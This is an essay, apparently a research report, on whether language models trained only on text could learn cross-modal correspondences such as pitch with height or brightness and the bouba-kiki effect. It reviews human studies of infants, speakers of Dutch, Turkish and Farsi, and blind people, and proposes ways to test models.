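# Do Language Models Learn Cross-Modal Correspondences Such as Pitch and Height from Text Alone?

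## Cross-modal correspondences, conceptual metaphor and what learning them from text would mean

A cross-modal correspondence is a match that most people make between a feature of one sense and a feature of another. The best-known cases involve pitch. People tend to pair the higher of two notes with the higher of two positions (the pitch-height mapping), the smaller of two objects and the brighter of two lights. People also match speech sounds to shapes. When asked to assign the invented names "bouba" and "kiki" to a rounded drawing and a spiky one, they tend to call the rounded one "bouba". This bouba-kiki effect is a case of sound symbolism, a regular link between the sounds of a word and what the word seems to mean.

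Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be trained on text alone, without any sound or images. If such a model still makes these matches, such as pairing high notes with small, bright things, then the text must somehow carry them. The question of what text carries also extends beyond the senses, because people talk about good and bad in terms of height and light.

### Matching without synaesthesia

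Psychologists measure correspondences in two main ways. The direct way is to ask people for a match. *How many categories are there in crossmodal correspondences?* (Ohtake, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which listeners plugged a peg into a panel at the spot a sound seemed to represent, and they put higher frequencies higher up. The indirect way is to measure reaction times. People sort pictures as fast as they can while ignoring a tone, and they are quicker when the tone fits the picture. Asking a language model a typed question uses the direct method.

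Words alone can elicit cross-modal correspondences. Spence and Di Stefano (2026), in *Aligning sensations*, define correspondences as holding between features that are physically present "or else merely imagined". Motoki, Marks and Velasco (2023), in *Reflections on crossmodal correspondences*, cite an online study in which people who saw only descriptions reliably matched "heavier" with "red" rather than "yellow", and "boulder" with "sour" rather than "sweet". Researchers can therefore ask people and text-only models much the same questions.

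Correspondences differ from synaesthesia, the uncommon condition in which one sensation brings on another. Some synaesthetes see bright colours when they hear high notes, while other people, as *Synesthesia, at and near its borders* puts it, only "recognize" the likeness. Synaesthetic pairings are also absolute, so a given note has a particular colour, whereas correspondences are mostly relative. Motoki and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the size of a shape while a tone of medium pitch played. The tone counted as high after a lower one, and sped up responses to small shapes, but counted as low after a higher one. A fair test of a correspondence therefore needs a comparison, such as between two notes, because a question about a single note may have no right answer.

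Spence and Di Stefano add that correspondences work in both directions and are transitive, so if high goes with bright and bright goes with small, high should go with small. According to them, synaesthesia has neither property. Motoki and colleagues still consider it an open question whether correspondences work in both directions.

### Four proposed sources

Researchers are less sure why people make these matches than that they do. Charles Spence, an Oxford psychologist, classifies the matches by origin, and his *Exploring Group Differences in the Crossmodal Correspondences* (2022) lists four kinds. Structural correspondences come from the way the nervous system codes sensation. For instance, louder sounds and brighter lights may both make neurons fire faster, which would give loudness and brightness a common code. The evidence for this is thin. *Coloured hearing, colour music, colour organs*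 gives a similar account of pitch and brightness but acknowledges a lack of robust empirical support. Statistical correspondences come from regularities in the world. Large objects tend to make lower sounds than small ones, so anyone who can see and hear could learn to link pitch with size. Semantic correspondences come from shared vocabulary, as when English speakers use "high" and "low" for both pitch and position. Affective correspondences come from a shared feeling. People match sweet tastes with rounded shapes, perhaps because they find both pleasant.

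A single correspondence can have several of these sources, and the pitch-height mapping is the usual example. Motoki and colleagues also warn that the scheme classifies observations without explaining them. The link between pitch and size shows why this matters. It has the tidiest physical explanation. Yet in a study they cite of nearly 500 children, only the oldest, from about eleven and a half, matched high pitch with small size, while children of every age matched high pitch with brightness.

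These sources differ in how a language model could learn from them. A text-only model, meaning one trained without images or audio, has no neurons that fire faster at loud noises and never hears large objects make low sounds. It can learn structural and statistical correspondences only from what people write about what they hear and see. Semantic correspondences are already in the vocabulary, as when "high" describes both pitch and position. They are the easiest kind for a text-only model to learn but also the hardest to interpret, because the model may link the two uses of "high" without linking pitch to position, which this report calls the shared-word problem.

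Ohtake and colleagues tried to separate the matches that share words from those that do not. They played 178 Japanese adults pairs of tones that differed in pitch or loudness and had them rate how well each tone fitted one or the other of two pictures. A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together from person to person, found one group of pairs for which Japanese has common terms, such as pitch with position and loudness with size, and another for which it does not, pitch with brightness and pitch with shape. The two groups were almost uncorrelated (.02), and a second experiment with 160 people again produced two factors. Pitch with size does not fit this split neatly, because it fell into the shared-word group although the researchers name no words that the two share. These participants also leaned slightly towards matching high pitch with *large* size, the reverse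 of the usual finding.

Pitch and brightness therefore seem to be a better test for a model than pitch and height. The advantage is reduced in English because English speakers also talk of a "bright" tone and a "sharp" note.

### Conceptual metaphor

A theory from linguistics bears on the same problem. In *Metaphors we live by* (2003, first published in 1980), Lakoff and Johnson argue that everyday speech follows established patterns in which people understand one domain in terms of another. One pattern, which they write as ARGUMENT IS WAR, underlies "he attacked every weak point" and "your claims are indefensible". Another, MORE IS UP, underlies "my income rose", and they suggest that it has a physical basis, since adding to a pile raises its level. GOOD IS UP is a related pattern.

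Lakoff and Johnson claim that English speakers use such phrases because they think of arguments partly as battles. In *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, Lakoff (1993) makes the same case with LOVE IS A JOURNEY. He treats "we've hit a dead-end street" and "their marriage is on the rocks" as products of one mapping, not as the unrelated figures of speech they would be if metaphor were only wording. In this mapping, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles. People use the mapping to reason about love. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can get it moving, sit in it or abandon it, and a couple who say "we're stuck" face the corresponding choices. The mapping also lets people understand a phrase they have never met, such as a song lyric about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love.

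McGlone (2007), in *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?*, objects that this evidence is circular. Researchers infer that people think of theories as buildings because they talk about theories in building terms, then use that way of thinking to explain the talk. McGlone says that to break the circle, a researcher would have to find two cultures with different idioms and show that their members also reason differently in a nonverbal task. Psychologists have since run many nonverbal experiments, particularly on GOOD IS UP, so the objection is now weaker for people. It applies almost unchanged to a language model, whose only evidence about anything is wording.

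McGlone also follows the psychologist Gregory Murphy in separating a strong version of the theory from a weak one. In the strong version, an abstract concept has no structure of its own and takes all of it from another concept. If people understood theories entirely as buildings, they would wonder about a theory's stairwells and sprinkler systems, but they don't. In the weak version, the concept of a theory has its own structure, which has become similar to that of a building through long exposure to building idioms. The weak version describes fairly well what could happen to a text-only model, since such a model is exposed to the same idioms. Lakoff and Johnson would probably disagree with the comparison, because they hold that a metaphor helps anyone understand a concept "only by virtue of its experiential basis", and a text-only model has no body to supply one. They also admit that they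 know little about what those bases are.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text. Its developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given passage. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did follow, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this with more text. No part of this procedure deals explicitly with pitch or brightness, but a model will be better at continuing "the hinge gave a thin, high" if its internal numbers somehow reflect what squeaks are like.

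A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the token's representation and changes as the model processes the surrounding words. "High" starts with the same vector in "a high shelf" and "a high note" but ends up with a different one in each. Each vector can be pictured as a point in space, where words that people use in similar ways tend to lie near each other.

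A direction is a line through that space along which one property varies. To find a direction for size, a researcher can subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" to get a vector *d*. The score of any other word *w* on size is then (*w* · *d*) / |*d*|, which is the word's position along the line. Researchers call this method semantic projection. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "large" is (3, 2) and "small" is (−1, −1), then *d* is (4, 3), with length 5. If "elephant" is (2, 4), it scores (8 + 12) / 5 = 4, and if "mouse" is (1, −3), it scores (4 − 9) / 5 = −1. Researchers can also score "piccolo" and "tuba" on this line to test whether the vectors associate high pitch with small size.

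### Text in training and text at test

Many of the chatbots that researchers have questioned about correspondences were trained on more than text. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, for example, on text, images and audio. A typed test of such a model looks the same as a test of a text-only model, but images and audio have also shaped its parameters. If it calls the rounded shape "bouba", researchers cannot tell from the typed exchange whether the answer comes from text, images or both.

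Some studies explicitly work with sound. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) examines sound symbolism in models that take audio as well as text. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) played recorded human speech to eight speech models and found that those with publicly released weights failed specifically at connecting audio with visual input. We can learn a lot from such results about models that process audio, but very little about what models can learn from text. The cleanest evidence on that question comes from models whose developers document that they were trained only on text.

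Even then, the model has indirect access to perception. People who see and hear wrote nearly all of the text, and they described a lot of what they saw and heard.

### Four grades of acquisition

"The model has learned the correspondence" can mean at least four things, and they call for different tests.

| Grade | What it requires | A test with pitch and brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | The model gives the correspondence when asked | Ask whether people match high notes with light or dark colours |
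| Applying | The model extends the match to new items | Describe unfamiliar sounds and ask for a shade of grey to fit each |
| Arrangement | The match shows in the layout of the representations | Score names of instruments along the line from "dark" to "bright" and compare the scores with the instruments' pitch |
| Use | The model's answers depend on that layout | Shift the representation of a tone towards "high-pitched" and see whether the model now picks a lighter shade |

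A model's ability to state a correspondence is weak evidence that it has learned it, because psychologists have written about these effects for a century and the model may simply be repeating them. Testing with new items makes repetition less likely, and there is reason to think a model can state a correspondence without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, yet often failed to classify, produce or edit examples of them. Models newer than those of mid-2025 may well do better, but a correct definition still does not guarantee correct application.

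Textbook recitation is less likely to explain how a model arranges concepts internally, but shared words can still distort that arrangement. "High-pitched" may be close to "high up" only because both contain "high". Researchers can reduce this problem by using words such as "piccolo" and "tuba", which don't name a position. They can also look for second-order similarity, where the distances among the members of one domain follow the same pattern as the distances among the members of another. For example, if sounds that are far apart correspond to shades that are also far apart, the two domains have a similar structure even if no sound is close to any shade.

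Showing that a model uses a correspondence requires an intervention on its internal representations, because a researcher may find a direction that encodes the correspondence but plays no part in the model's answers. A model can also meet one grade of learning without meeting another. It could describe the bouba-kiki effect without having internal representations arranged to match, or have that arrangement and still give the wrong answer when asked.

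## How people come to match pitch with height

Psychologists have some evidence that the world, the listener's ears and brain, and language all contribute to how people match pitch with height. Of these, language matters most for a text-only model.

### Hearing high notes higher up

People tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right partly by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there, but this comparison doesn't help them judge the height of a sound straight ahead. In 1930 the psychologist Carroll Pratt played tones from directly in front of his listeners, who, according to *The monaural localization of tonal stimuli*, heard the high-pitched ones as coming from above the low-pitched ones. Pitch therefore affects where a sound seems to be, as well as which position people pick when asked for a match. The cause is harder to determine, because adults who hear notes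 this way have usually also spent their lives calling them high and low.

In later reaction-time experiments, cited in *The Thickness of Musical Pitch* (Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues, 2011), people identified tones by pressing keys, and were faster when a high tone called for an upper key and a low tone for a lower one. They weren't asked about position, so the mapping must have affected them without their trying to apply it. But words can produce similar effects. *Crossmodal correspondence of elevation/pitch and size/pitch is driven by real-world features* (McEwan, Kritikos and Zeljko, 2024) describes an experiment on pitch and size in which researchers replaced the tones with the spoken words "high" and "low", and the words still affected responses to large and small objects.

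In *Musicians are more consistent* (Küssner, Tidhar and colleagues, 2014), 64 adults moved one hand to represent changing tones, and they tended to raise it when the pitch rose. Musically trained people did this more consistently, so playing an instrument or reading notation may strengthen the mapping between pitch and height. But in an experiment that Küssner and colleagues cite, people imagined a figure moving down to a rising pitch if the sound was also getting quieter, so the mapping is not fixed.

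### What the world and the ear contribute

Parise, Knorre and Ernst (2014), in *Natural Auditory Scene Statistics Shapes Human Spatial Hearing*, looked for the origin of the mapping in everyday sound. They used a directional microphone to record tens of thousands of samples indoors and outdoors, in towns and in the countryside. Sounds of higher frequency (the number of vibrations per second, which people hear as pitch) tended to come from higher up. Fitzgerald (2014), in *Our spatial sense of pitch*, suggests that this may be because the sources of high-pitched sounds, such as birds, are higher up than those of low-pitched sounds, such as footsteps, or because the ground absorbs some frequencies more than others.

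McEwan and colleagues reported that the pattern was clearest between 1,000 and 6,000 hertz (vibrations per second). Middle C is about 262 hertz, and most of the tones in the experiments below are under 1,000. If people get the mapping from this regularity, they must extend it to lower notes.

The head and outer ear filter sound differently depending on where it comes from. Parise and colleagues found that this filter lets through more high-frequency energy from sounds that arrive from above. To separate the effect of the ears from that of the surroundings, they tilted volunteers sideways in a chair and played sounds from several loudspeakers. A bias that comes from the ears should tilt with the listener and point towards the top of the head, while one that comes from the surroundings should still point towards the ceiling. They found both biases. Fitzgerald reports that listeners placed narrow-band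 sounds between 1,400 and 8,000 hertz too high relative to both their own bodies and the room. The separation isn't perfect, because people keep their heads upright most of the time and could learn a head-centred bias from experience.

These recordings show that the world contains a pattern people could learn, but they don't show that each person learns it. In Bielefeld University's *Why auditory pitch and spatial elevation get high together* (2014), Parise suggests that the shape of the ear may have evolved to match the environment. The university's statement also raises the possibility that mappings like this one influenced language. On that view, people call notes high because they already hear them as high, and a text-only model could pick up the mapping secondhand from their vocabulary.

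McEwan and colleagues tested a prediction of the environmental account. If people have learned a fact about the world, the mapping should depend on where an object is, not on where its image falls on the retina. To separate the two, the researchers asked 27 people to follow a cross to the upper or lower part of a screen. In one condition, a dot then appeared on the cross, so it was high or low on the screen but at the centre of the person's gaze. In the other, the dot always appeared in the middle of the screen, so it was above or below the person's gaze. A tone played through noise at the same moment, and people had to say which of two pitches it was.

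People were right 78.7 per cent of the time when the dot's position on the screen matched the tone and 67.9 per cent when it clashed. When only the dot's position on the retina varied, matching the tone made no reliable difference (69.1 against 70.7 per cent). The researchers did not check that people moved their eyes as instructed, but the result would be hard to explain if most had not.

A second, less convincing experiment, with 26 people, used drawn perspective to vary how large a cylinder looked without changing its size on the retina, and the reverse. A fitting apparent size improved accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and a fitting retinal size by 2.3, and only the first improvement was statistically significant. However, McEwan and colleagues tested the two conditions separately, and the figures are close enough that there is little reason to think the effects differ.

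Even the clearer result with position is not evidence that people learn the mapping from the world rather than from language. McEwan and colleagues acknowledge that people use words such as "big" for how large things are, not for how much of the retina they fill. "High" likewise describes where a thing is, not where its image falls on the retina, so someone who had learned the mapping entirely from the word would presumably also respond to the dot's place on the screen.

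### Infants and speakers without height words

Studies of infants can test whether people match pitch with height before they learn language. In *Preverbal infants' sensitivity to synaesthetic cross-modality correspondences* (2010), Walker and colleagues showed 3- to 4-month-olds a changing display while a tone changed in pitch. The infants looked longer when the two changes matched, such as when a ball rose with a rising tone. Walker and colleagues took this as the strongest indication so far that such correspondences are "an unlearned aspect of perception".

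Lewkowicz and Minar (2014) disagreed, reporting null results in *Infants Are Not Sensitive to Synaesthetic Cross-Modality Correspondences*. Walker, Bremner and colleagues (2014) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Preverbal infants are sensitive to cross-sensory correspondences*, calling the dispute "much ado about the null results". Null results are weak evidence that infants lack the mapping, because infants get bored and fussy and their looking times vary a lot. They do suggest that the effect is hard to reproduce.

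A third group, Dolscheid, Hunnius and colleagues, used Walker's procedure with 20 Dutch 4-month-olds in *Prelinguistic Infants Are Sensitive to Space-Pitch Associations Found Across Cultures* (2014). A ball moved up and down a screen while the pitch of a sliding whistle rose and fell, either with the ball or against it. The infants watched for an average of 31.7 seconds when the pitch moved with the ball and 26.1 seconds when it moved against it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06, where the usual cutoff is .05).

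Another 20 infants watched a tube grow thicker and thinner. They looked for 24.4 seconds when a thin tube went with a high pitch and 19.4 seconds when the pairing was reversed (p = .04). The evidence was stronger when the two groups were combined (p = .006), and there was no sign that the effect differed between height and thickness.

So 4-month-olds probably have some version of the pitch-height mapping, but they weren't necessarily born with it. Dolscheid, Hunnius and colleagues point out that these infants may already have learned that larger people have deeper voices. They may also have felt their larynx rise when they made higher sounds. Newborns would be better evidence, and McEwan and colleagues cite a later study by Walker's group in which infants with a median age of 44 hours also preferred matching displays. They add that dogs, chimpanzees and tortoises show some cross-modal correspondences,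 so shared words can't fully explain correspondences in general.

Researchers can also study adults whose language doesn't describe pitch as height, and the usual example is the Kreung of north-eastern Cambodia. Dolscheid, Çelik and colleagues (2020), in *Space-pitch associations differ in their susceptibility to language*, cite research by Parkinson and colleagues in which Kreung speakers appeared to match high pitch with high position. They object that the research tested only height and that people may have several mappings available, so a Kreung listener might match pitch with height when that is the only choice but prefer a different mapping.

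Catalan has no shared pair of words for pitch and height either, according to McEwan and colleagues. Catalan speakers still respond better when pitch and height agree, but the effect is larger in those who speak English as a second language. People seem able to acquire the mapping without the vocabulary and then strengthen it by learning the words.

### Height languages and thickness languages

Many languages describe pitch in terms other than height, although Parise and colleagues call the use of spatial terms for pitch universal. Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues list several. High and low notes are light and heavy for the Kpelle of Liberia, young and old for the Suyá of the Amazon basin, and weak and strong for the Bashi of central Africa. In Farsi, Turkish and Zapotec, high notes are "thin" and low notes "thick". Dolscheid, Çelik and colleagues (2022) note in *Children's associations between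 space and pitch are differentially shaped by language* that speakers of 'Are'are, an Austronesian language, do use height but call a high-pitched tone "low" or "down".

Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues asked whether these differences in wording affect what people do when they aren't using words. They tested 40 speakers of Dutch, which uses height words for pitch, and 40 speakers of Farsi. Participants heard one of nine notes, a semitone apart, while looking at a line on a screen, and then sang the note back. The line varied in height for half of each group and in thickness for the other half, independently of the note.

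Dutch speakers still sang slightly higher when the line was higher, and Farsi speakers when it was thinner. Thickness had no reliable effect on the Dutch speakers, nor height on the Farsi speakers. This difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for how well people read music, which could have influenced the results because both cultures write high notes higher on the staff.

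Participants might have been silently naming the notes. The researchers consider this unlikely, since neighbouring notes were too close for ordinary words to distinguish. I don't think that settles it, because a vague sense of "high" could presumably still affect the voice.

Comparing two language groups can't show that language caused the difference between them, so the researchers ran a training experiment. Sixty Dutch speakers spent about 20 minutes typing the missing words into 196 sentences. Half the sentences compared objects, such as a pillar and a finger, and half compared sounds, such as a flute and a bass. One group chose between "thicker" and "thinner", and the other between "higher" and "lower". Nobody told the first group how thickness corresponded to pitch, and they worked it out from examples and feedback on their answers. Everyone then did the singing task with lines of varying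 thickness.

After training, thickness affected the singing of people who had practised thickness words (a slope of 1.46, where zero means no effect) but not of those who had practised height words (0.08). This is the most relevant human result for text-only models, because training on written sentences alone changed how people sang.

However, the statistics are weaker than the description suggests. The difference between the two trained groups was not statistically significant (p = .07). Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues describe the thickness-trained group as statistically indistinguishable from native Farsi speakers, but the slopes of those two groups differed by 1.39, about as much as those of the two trained groups (1.38). The participants also already knew what a flute and a bass sound like. The sentences gave them a new way to relate sounds and thicknesses they had experienced, which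 is easier than learning about sound from sentences alone.

Later work complicated the contrast between the two kinds of language. Dolscheid, Çelik and colleagues gave 40 Dutch and 40 Turkish adults a simpler task, which was to hear a tone and choose the picture that fitted it better. Dutch speakers matched high pitch with thinness 95 per cent of the time, although Dutch does not describe pitch that way, and Turkish speakers did so 87 per cent of the time. For height, Dutch speakers matched high pitch with a high position 92 per cent of the time, but Turkish speakers did so only 32 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the Turkish speakers were matching high pitch with a low position more often than not.

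The reversal probably came from the order of the tasks. All participants first did a task that set the two mappings against each other by offering a thick line high on the screen and a thin line low on it. Turkish speakers chose by thickness in 85 per cent of those trials, which meant repeatedly pairing a high note with a low position, and they seem to have carried on doing so. Another 24 Turkish speakers, tested online on height alone, made the usual match 66 per cent of the time, which is above chance but well below the Dutch figure. Musical notation can't easily explain the gap, because the first Turkish group read music better than the Dutch group did.

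### Children who put high notes low

If the mapping is present at four months and language only strengthens it, young children should match high notes with high positions. Dolscheid, Çelik and colleagues tested this with 80 Dutch- and 80 Turkish-speaking children aged 5 to 11. The children heard a tone and chose between a ball at the top and a ball at the bottom of a grid, or between a thin tube and a thick one. The table gives the percentage of choices that paired high pitch with high position or with thinness, the usual matches. Guessing would again give 50 per cent.

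| Age | Height, Dutch | Height, Turkish | Thickness, Dutch | Thickness, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 58 |
| 7 | 39 | 37 | 78 | 76 |
| 9 | 59 | 19 | 66 | 94 |
| 11 | 71 | 13 | 89 | 99 |

Dutch children did not reliably match pitch with height until they were 11, also the age at which they first reliably understood the Dutch words for "high" and "low" when applied to notes. Turkish children grew steadily more likely to make the opposite match, and by 11 they put the high note at the bottom 87 per cent of the time.

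Thickness was easier for both groups. Dutch 5-year-olds correctly picked which of two notes "sings thin" 75 per cent of the time, although they had never heard the expression used that way. This seems at odds with the study that Motoki and colleagues cite, in which only the oldest children matched high pitch with small size. Thickness may be easier than overall size, or differences between the tasks may explain the results.

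Turkish does not describe high notes as low, so the language doesn't explain the Turkish reversal. Children may treat height as another kind of size. A child who has learned that greater thickness goes with lower pitch, and who thinks of a high position as "more", would then put the low note at the top. This resembles polarity correspondence, the idea that people match opposites by their default or "plus" ends. Or some children may have carried over a strategy from the thickness task, as the Turkish adults seem to have done from theirs. About half of the Dutch 5- and 7-year-olds also reversed the height match, which suggests that the tendency doesn't depend on knowing thickness words.

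The children's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that infants learn or inherit the mapping and keep it. However, looking longer at a moving ball is a different response from choosing between two still ones, and a 7-year-old making a deliberate choice may not be able to draw on the preference an infant shows. The study also compared different children at each age, so it can't show how any individual child changed. Still, it undermines the idea that a regularity in the world is enough to give people a dependable pitch-height mapping, because Turkish children presumably encounter the same regularity and ended up with the opposite match.

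### What is left for language to supply

Dolscheid, Hunnius and colleagues propose that infants start with several mappings and that language changes their relative strength. On this account, each time a Dutch child hears someone call a note high, the link between pitch and height gets a little stronger and the link between pitch and thickness gets weaker. The adult data fit this reasonably well if the competition between the two links is uneven. The link with thickness is strong even without support from vocabulary, perhaps because large animals and objects make lower sounds, whereas the link with height seems to need that support.

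The mapping that researchers study most depends heavily on wording, which is encouraging for a model that learns only from text. But the participants in every experiment here could already hear and had experienced up and down, so none of the designs shows that language can create a mapping from nothing. People who have never had one of the senses involved, such as those blind from birth, are a closer comparison for a text-only model.

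The differences among languages also suggest a test. A model that has learned only from words used for both pitch and height or thickness should match high pitch with high position when trained on Dutch or English, and with thinness when trained on Turkish or Farsi. If models instead learn from descriptions of birdsong, footsteps, flutes and basses, one trained on Turkish should still show some of the pitch-height mapping, and one trained on Dutch should show the thickness mapping even though no common Dutch expression links pitch with thickness.

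## What blind people show about learning correspondences from words

People blind from birth learn the same language as sighted people but never see colour. If they still match red with heaviness, they most likely learned to do so from language. They are therefore the closest human comparison for a text-only model, although they can still hear, touch and move.

### Colour and weight

Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 92 people from Italy and Belgium to choose whether a lemon is fast or slow, whether a boulder is sweet or sour, and whether red or yellow is heavier. Half had gone completely blind before the age of three and had no visual memory of colour. The other half were sighted people who matched the blind participants in sex and were similar in age and education.

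Both groups judged red to be heavier. The published test statistics correspond to 42 of the 46 sighted people (91 per cent) and 31 of the 46 blind people (67 per cent). Both figures are reliably above chance, and the difference between them is statistically significant (p = .015). Both groups reliably called a boulder sour, and neither had a reliable opinion about lemons. Because blind people can touch boulders and taste sour things, Barilari and colleagues rely on the colour question.

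The researchers conclude that the blind participants probably learned the match between colour and weight from patterns in language, and that seeing colours strengthens it. The first conclusion is hard to avoid, because there is no obvious way to hear or feel that something is red. But the participants could have learned that red is heavy without being told so, since someone who knows that bricks are red and straw is yellow could work it out from the weight of the objects. The second conclusion is less certain, because sighted people may pay more attention to talk about colour and so get more practice with the same verbal patterns. Both conclusions rest on a single question that each person answered once.

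Many blind people know how colours relate to each other. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that colours form a circle. The relations among their colour concepts therefore resemble the relations among colours they have never seen, which is called second-order similarity. But blind people don't always use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups.

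### Pitch and height

Blind people also call notes high and low, so if that vocabulary is enough to teach the pitch-height mapping, they should have learned it. Antovic and Bennett (2012), in *Conceptualization of Musical Elements in Sighted and Blind Children*, played blind ten-year-olds ten pairs of contrasting sounds, such as a high tone and a low one, and asked them to describe each sound. The children mostly used spatial terms, and the opposites they chose differed little, if at all, from those of sighted children.

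Blind adults don't always link pitch with height. In *Listening in the Dark*, Eitan, Ornoy and Granot (2012) asked people who were blind from birth or early life how changes in pitch, loudness and tempo relate to features of motion. Sighted people tended to link changes in pitch with vertical motion, but the blind participants didn't. In a second experiment, participants rated how well ten pairs of opposites described two musical passages, one higher than the other. The blind participants mostly agreed with the sighted ones, even about lightness.

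A learner that relied on shared words would presumably do the reverse and link pitch with height more readily than with lightness. However, the two tasks were different, since rating opposites as metaphors is largely about language and relating music to movement is less so.

Deroy, Fasiello and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiated audio-tactile correspondences in sighted and blind individuals*, tested the mapping through touch. A small device pulled the skin of one fingertip so that a bar seemed to move out towards the tip or in towards the palm. Participants used two mouse buttons to sort both these movements and tones that rose or fell. In some blocks the rising tone shared a button with the outward movement, and in others with the inward one.

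Fourteen sighted people took about 8 per cent longer to respond when the rising tone shared a button with the inward movement. For 12 early blind people and 12 who had lost their sight after the age of five, the arrangement of the buttons made almost no difference. Deroy and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with a semantic origin, because blind people also speak of pitch rising and falling and so should have been able to apply the same idea to the finger.

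That argument assumes that people thought of the outward movement as upward. The researchers avoided labeling the movements that way, and the effect in sighted people was just as large when their forearm lay flat and nothing moved upward. Sighted people may still have pictured a finger pointing up. If blind people's mapping is mainly a link between words, there is little reason to expect it to affect a movement that nobody has described in those words.

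A key-pressing task gave the opposite result. Twenty-three early blind people and 23 blindfolded sighted people heard single notes and decided whether each came from a wind instrument or a keyboard instrument. They answered by pressing the space bar or a key in the top row of a computer keyboard. Pitch was irrelevant to the question, but people still responded faster to high notes with the upper key and to low notes with the lower one (p = .002). There was no sign that the effect was weaker in the blind group.

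Differences between the tasks could explain much of this conflict. The key-pressing task used steady notes, with about three octaves between the low and high ones, and people reached for an upper or lower key. In the fingertip experiment, each tone slid up or down from the same starting pitch in a quarter of a second, and people clicked left or right. Eitan and colleagues' negative result also involved changing pitch and movement. Early blind people may therefore link a steady pitch with a position without linking a rising pitch with an upward movement.

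Early blind people may also have had less chance to learn about movement. In *Encoding audio motion*, Finocchietti, Cappagli and Gori (2015) tested how well people followed a moving sound. Early blind people did badly in the lower part of the space. Their average error was 271 millimetres, against 65 for people who had gone blind later. But this doesn't explain why late blind people also failed to show the fingertip effect. Deroy and colleagues suggest that people may need continued vision to keep the mapping.

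Even the positive result isn't evidence that blind people learned the mapping from words, because they can hear that high-pitched sounds tend to come from above, a regularity that Parise and colleagues recorded, and can feel their larynx rise when they sing a high note. On the other hand, a computer keyboard usually lies flat, so its "upper" key is farther away, not higher. If the keyboard lay flat in the experiment, both groups were responding partly to a convention about which end of a keyboard is the top, and people may well learn that convention through language.

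### Rounded and spiky shapes

People seldom discuss whether a word sounds round, so language gives blind people less direct help with the bouba-kiki effect. Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2019) tested the effect by touch in *A Protracted Sensitive Period Regulates the Development of Cross-Modal Sound–Shape Associations*. Participants felt a smooth object and a spiky one in a bag and took out the "bouba" or the "kiki", repeating this with four different pairs. Fifteen people blind from birth did not reliably make the usual match, but sighted people did, as did 12 people who had gone blind after the age of 12, including one who had been blind for 39 years.

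The researchers also tested people whose cataracts had been surgically removed. Thirty had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and 24 had developed cataracts during childhood. Neither group reliably made the usual match, whether they touched the objects or looked at drawings. Sourav and colleagues conclude that children need good vision during a sensitive period, which ends sometime before age 12, to acquire the effect, and that they then keep it even if they later lose their sight.

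*Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* (Piller, Senna and Ernst, 2023) disputes the sensitive period. Its patients had also been born with cataracts and had surgery years later. Among those tested within six months of surgery, 58 per cent matched "bouba" with the rounded shape, which is close to guessing, compared with 91 per cent of those tested later and 93 per cent of sighted people. But the two groups were made up of different patients, and judging by the test statistics, each probably had only about a dozen people.

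Piller and colleagues suggest that their solid black shapes, with deeper spikes, were easier for people with poor eyesight to make out than the outlines Sourav's group used. That could explain why the earlier patients failed with drawings, but not why they also failed by touch.

Neither experiment found a reliable effect in people who had never seen. Bottini, Barilari and Collignon (2019), in *Sound symbolism in sighted and blind*, did find one in 30 early blind Italians, who felt similar objects and heard the names "maluma" and "takete". They made the usual match in an average of 3.13 out of four trials, compared with 3.63 for sighted people, and the difference was not statistically significant. These names may have made the task easier because they contrast soft, continuous consonants with abrupt ones, whereas the *b* in "bouba" and the *k* in "kiki" both briefly block the flow of air.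 Small samples may also have hidden a weak effect in the other two experiments. In Piller and colleagues' experiment, 65 per cent of blind people made the usual match.

Bottini and colleagues also found that some blind people chose names by meaning rather than sound. One called a rounded object "takete" because the word reminded the participant of the Italian *tacco* (heel) and the object was shaped like a foot. A text-only model learns many associations of this kind, and this one led the participant away from the usual match.

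### Which matches survive without sight

In *The role of visual experience in the emergence of cross-modal correspondences*, Hamilton-Fletcher, Pisanski and colleagues (2018) tested a larger sample of 59 blind and 63 sighted people on five matches between pitch and things people can feel. Matching pitch with size and weight did not depend on having seen, but matching pitch with shape did. Matches with texture and softness seemed to appear only in response to blindness. As Sourav and colleagues describe this result, early blind people consistently matched higher pitch with smoother or softer textures, and sighted people didn't.

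For each match, the table lists the results for people blind from birth or early life and the ways they could have learned it other than through language.

| Correspondence | Result in early blind people | Possible sources besides language |
|---|---|---|
| Red with heaviness | Present but weaker | None obvious |
| Pitch with lightness | Present when rating opposites | None obvious |
| Pitch with position | Present when pressing keys | Hearing where sounds come from, feeling the larynx move |
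| Changing pitch with movement | Absent in two experiments | Hearing moving sounds, feeling the larynx move |
| Pitch with size or weight | Present | Hearing and handling objects |
| Speech sounds with shape | Mixed | Handling objects, feeling the mouth move |

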